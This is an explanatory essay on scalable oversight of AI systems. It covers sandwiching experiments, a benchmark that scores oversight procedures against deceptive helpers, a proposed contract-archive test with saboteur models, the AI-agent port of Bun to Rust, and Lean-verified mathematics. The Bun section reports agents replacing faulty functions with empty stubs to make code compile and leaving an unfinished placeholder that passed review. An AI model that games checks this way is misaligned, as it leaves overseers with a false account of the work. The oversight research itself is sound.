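Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind in 2021 and called them *sandwiching*, because the model knows more about the task than the people who supervise it but less than a second group, who only grade the result. For example, labellers who can read only a paper's abstract might train a model to answer questions about the full text, which the model can read. People who have read the full text then grade the answers.

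The labellers can't grade the answers themselves, because answers that merely looked good to them would then count as successes. The model must also be able to give better answers than the labellers could give alone, since otherwise there is nothing better for the procedure to elicit.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment in which people answered questions about long stories against a timer, with help from an unreliable AI assistant. The instructions suggested asking the assistant for quotations and searching the story to confirm they were real. They also warned that the assistant tended not to contradict its earlier answers, so participants could reset it to clear an early mistake. The experiment therefore tested whether people could use an assistant that was sometimes wrong, which is closer to real oversight than giving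 them a perfect one.

### Scoring the procedure separately from the helper

An overseer can score well without checking the model's answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes the model. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time. A judge who followed OpenTrust would have been right just as often, but only because the model happened to be honest.

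Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much a model gains by being honest. They have it argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. If p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer in the first run, and p_F her probability for the false answer in the second, the *agent score difference* is

log p_T − log p_F.

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and honesty gives the model no advantage.

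In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems, some helpers had a calculator, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. Debate gave honesty a bigger advantage than any other procedure tested. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Adding more turns made no significant difference, although such simple problems probably leave little for longer debates to settle.

The trial depended on models that argued for false answers when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently. The judge could also read every problem in full, so the results provide no evidence about large objects.

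A benchmark can also be easier than its designers think. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audits tests of AI agents for shortcuts. It distinguishes between tasks that contain a shortcut, agents that use it, and scores that overstate an agent's ability as a result. In one task, labels revealed which items the agent was meant to select. In another, inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. An oversight experiment could contain a similar shortcut if, for instance, all the planted errors had the same date.

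### What a demonstration has to show

The table lists seven requirements for a convincing demonstration and where each comes from.

| Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| The object exceeds what the overseer can read by a stated factor | Sandwiching; stating the factor is added here |
| The experimenters know the truth by a route closed to the overseer | Sandwiching |
| Some helpers are wrong or hostile | The 2022 experiment and Sudhir and colleagues |
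| Some questions depend on the whole object | Added here |
| The overseer supervises a change as well as an answer | Added here |
| The experimenters measure cost as the object grows | Added here |
| The procedure beats both the overseer alone and plain trust in the helper | Sandwiching and Sudhir and colleagues, combined here |

The list should include global questions, such as the one about conflicting clauses, because a procedure could find every cancellation clause in the archive and still miss the conflict over the Leeds warehouse. Overseers who supervise a change also face the risk that it will damage text nobody meant to touch.

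The work a method requires has to be measured at several sizes, because a method that is practical at one size can be impractical at the next. With 200 subjects, the index for the million-word archive left 245,000 pairs of passages to compare. An archive ten times as long with the same subjects would leave about 25 million, roughly 100 times as many.

### A specimen test on the archive

The experimenters first need an archive in which they know every conflict. Lawyers would take far too long to compare every pair of clauses by hand, so the experimenters start with a table that a program can check. Each row records one duty, permission or exclusion, along with who it applies to, where and when. The program compares all the rows and removes any conflicts. A language model then writes each row out as a clause of about 50 words. The experimenters make ten archives, with different companies and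 subjects, so that the result doesn't depend on one index that happens to do well.

Next, the experimenters make 100 copies of these archives and plant one conflict in each. They change the table before the model writes the clauses, so the planted clauses don't stand out by their style. Each copy has a twin that differs by a single word and doesn't contain the conflict. For example, the insurance policy might exclude goods stored in Leeds in one and goods stored in Hull in the other. Half of the conflicts are between clauses on the same subject, and half are between clauses on different subjects, such as storage and insurance.

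The overseer works through all 200 versions in random order and decides whether any two clauses in each one conflict. A "yes" counts only if she names the conflicting pair. She can read 100 words before each judgement and make 100 judgements per version. The archive is 10,000 times as large as what she reads before one judgement and 100 times as large as everything she reads for one version.

She then repeats the test on 200 fresh versions, with one helper in ten replaced by a saboteur that knows the right answer and tries to make her give the wrong one. Ideally, the experimenters would train the saboteurs against the procedure instead of just instructing them to lie. Finding a conflict within one subject takes at least three correct calls, two to label the passages and one to compare them. If one helper handles each call, the chance that all three are honest is 0.9³, or 73%. With three helpers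 per call and a majority vote, the chance that all three calls have an honest majority is about 92%.

A reasonable pass mark would be 45 of the 50 conflicts of each kind, with at most five false alarms in the 100 versions without a conflict, both with and without saboteurs. Fifty conflicts of each kind are enough to separate good procedures from mediocre ones. A procedure that finds 80% of conflicts on average would reach 45 out of 50 about 5% of the time, while one that finds 95% would pass on both kinds about 93% of the time. With only ten conflicts and a pass mark of nine, the 80% procedure would pass 38% of the time. These figures assume that results for different copies are independent, which is only roughly true when ten copies share an archive.

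The experimenters should set the pass mark in advance, which Ought did not do with its settings for the film reviews. Choosing 90% is also a judgement, and a company that one conflict could ruin would want a higher mark. The index that compares passages only within a subject would probably fail on conflicts between subjects.

The unaided overseer used for comparison is the same kind of person, with equal time and a search function but no models. Without the search function, this baseline would be too easy to beat, because someone who read 1% of the clauses at random would see both clauses in a given conflicting pair about once in 10,000 attempts.

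In the plain-trust comparison, a single model reads the entire archive and the overseer repeats its answer. This can be hard to beat, and in the experiments with hidden stories, a model that read the whole story did better than people who judged debates about it. Debate's advantage is that it protects against a model that lies, so the plain-trust comparison needs saboteurs too. If an honest model finds 95% of the conflicts and one model in ten hides them all, plain trust finds about 86% on average.

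The experimenters test both methods on the same versions, so they can count the cases where the methods disagree. Suppose the procedure finds 15 conflicts that plain trust misses, and misses four that plain trust finds. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

In a test of supervising a change, a system must extend every 30-day notice period in an archive of contracts to 60 days. The archives include 30-day payment periods as decoys, and some contracts define their notice period in a distant schedule. The overseer receives 100 correct edits and 100 with one fault each. In 50 of the faulty edits, a notice period is still 30 days, and in the other 50, an unrelated clause has been altered. She should reject at least 45 of each kind and accept at least 90 of the correct edits. The missed notice periods should be harder to catch, since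 comparing pointers reveals the altered clauses.

Finally, the experimenters repeat the whole test with archives of 10,000 and 100,000 words, and record the calls, the money spent and the overseer's time. They might require that her time no more than doubles each time the archive grows tenfold.

The weakest part of this design is having the model write the clauses, because a clause may not match its row. Lawyers should read every planted pair and a random 300 other clauses. If all 300 match, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but an archive of 20,000 could still contain nearly 200 faulty clauses. When the overseer reports a conflict that nobody planted, lawyers can read the two clauses and decide whether it is real.

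Generated contracts will also be tidier than real ones. A follow-up could plant conflicts in a real archive. The experimenters could still count how many of the planted conflicts the overseer found, but they wouldn't know how many conflicts already in the archive she had missed.

A version of the experiment for opaque objects could store each contract as a code. The experimenters would delete a known term, such as a right to leave early, from half of the codes, and ask the overseer to identify those codes by reading their decoded descriptions. They would have to confirm the deletion without using the overseer's decoder, for example by having another model answer questions from the code.

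### A program too long to read

In 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, oversaw a change to a real object of about this size. The object was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash. He created Bun, but Anthropic now owns it and employs him, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. His account is therefore not independent, though it is detailed and admits many mistakes.

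Up to 64 agents worked at once for 11 days, writing as many as 1,300 lines a minute. At five seconds per line, a person would need about 27 working weeks to read the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust now in Bun. Someone reading ten hours a day during the port would have covered about a tenth of them.

Sumner mostly read things other than the finished code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then read the resulting guide and a table showing how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real differences between the old and new versions. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but doesn't say how much.

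When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, and they did so partly by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours. He could notice such patterns from a small sample because the agents repeated them in many places.

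Sumner used Bun's existing test suite to judge whether the port was ready, and merged the new version once every test passed on every platform. The tests were written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust, so they could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed himself that they were running.

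By 8 July, eight weeks later, people had found 19 new faults, and the team had fixed them all. Several came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the agents put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the program worked in debug builds but failed in some of the builds that users run. In another, the old program ignored a leftover byte at the end of some texts, while the new one crashed.

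The most instructive fault was a number that an agent had left in the code, marked in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it, so Bun could handle only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Anyone who read the comment could have seen that the work was unfinished, but the reviewers let it through and the tests passed.

Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed that his own copy of Claude Code contained it and noted that it appeared to be running on millions of devices. On 19 July, however, Bun's developers still offered the Rust version separately only as an early test version. Sumner also lists 128 old bugs that it fixes.

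The port looks successful as engineering. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because nobody knows how many mistakes the agents made in total. The 19 known faults could be most of the remaining faults or a small part of them. Someone could have estimated this by planting 100 known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers caught.

The reviewers' own reports also allow an estimate. If one reviewer finds a mistakes, another finds b, and c are on both lists, the total is about

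ab / c,

provided that the reviewers work independently and all mistakes are equally easy to find. For example, if one finds 80 and the other 75, with 60 in common, there are about 100 mistakes and both reviewers missed about five. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so the real number of missed mistakes would be higher.

The port also had an advantage over most tasks because the old program defined the right behaviour in nearly every case, and the tests already checked much of that behaviour with a clear pass or fail. A team building something new would first have to decide what the program should do.

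### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker can cover every case of a mathematical claim, while tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. A mathematician or a model writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The overseer doesn't need to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

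On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each result as solving its problem or making substantial progress on it. The release is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who relies on Lean to check the proofs can skip them and examine only the formal statements of the results.

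Somebody still has to examine those statements, because Lean proves only the statements as written. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. A formal statement in a research paper can be empty in the same way if its assumptions contradict one another, and this is much harder to notice. Conventions can also mislead a reader. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula may mean something unexpected in cases that a mathematician would have excluded. The reader also has to check every new definition that the statement uses.

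In October, OpenAI released far more mathematics, with less of it checked. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found these issues, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

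About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts has one main result, that leaves about 216 for people to check by reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. A proof checker would have caught a wrong sign in a formal proof, so the withdrawals are a reason to use them more widely.

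People soon ran short of time, as even the list of summaries was about 40 pages long. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That order seems right for overseers with limited time, because they need to check only the statement and definitions in each verified manuscript.

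An earlier challenge, First Proof, shows what happens without a checker. In it, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs for all ten in the organisers' own trials, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI then tried the problems with newer models, which did better, and sought experts' opinions on the results. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one solution the company had been confident in turned out to be wrong, so confidence was still an unreliable sign of correctness.

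The October release also gives a poor picture of how often the method works and how much computation it takes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced publishable results for roughly one in ten. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI didn't release times for individual problems or the instructions it gave the model, so outsiders can't tell how the computation needed grows with the length or difficulty of a proof.

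One case suggests that formal checking can take fairly little extra time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to write and check the proof in Lean. The institute that offers a prize for the problem called it "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review.

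A correct proof can also be of little use to people. Infobae cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, who wrote that a colleague couldn't understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. An overseer who only needs to know whether the proof is correct may accept one that people can't understand, but an overseer who wants to build on the result has to understand it.

People can spend their time on goals and definitions from the start. In Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, an experimental library of formal mathematics, people direct and review the plans and AI systems write everything else. Definitions will probably be hardest to review in subjects where they are in dispute. For example, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports further OpenAI results, confirmed with Lean, on whether certain theories in particle physics exist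 as mathematical objects. Lean can't confirm that the formal definition describes the theory physicists use.

The archive has the same difficulty. A program could prove that no two rows in a table of duties conflict, but the overseer would still need to know that the table matches the contracts and that the definition of a conflict is right. She can do much of that checking by comparing one row with one clause at a time, but deciding what counts as a conflict takes legal judgement that a proof checker can't provide.

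### The experiments against the criteria

In the table below, "ordinary errors" means that helpers made mistakes but nobody told or trained them to mislead. The last two columns show whether the procedure did better than the overseer working alone and better than simply trusting a helper. The results for film reviews are uncertain because Ought chose its settings afterwards, and the school mathematics trial didn't test simply trusting a helper. No experiment meets all seven requirements, and none measured how much work an overseer had to do on objects of increasing size.

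| Experiment | Too large or opaque | Truth known separately | Bad helpers | Global questions | Change supervised | Cost as size grows | Beats overseer alone | Beats plain trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided film reviews | Large | Yes | Hostile | Some | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Book summaries | Large | Yes | Ordinary errors | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hidden-story debates | Large | Yes | Hostile | Few | No | No | Yes | No |
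| School mathematics benchmark | Neither | Yes | Hostile | No | No | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Million-step puzzle | Long, but no overseer | Yes | Ordinary errors | Yes | Yes | Estimated, for models only | No overseer | No overseer |
| Descriptions of activations | Opaque | Partly | Ordinary errors | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bun port | Large | Partly | Ordinary errors | Some | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested |
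| Machine-checked mathematics | Large | Partly | Ordinary errors | Yes | No | No | Not tested | Not tested |
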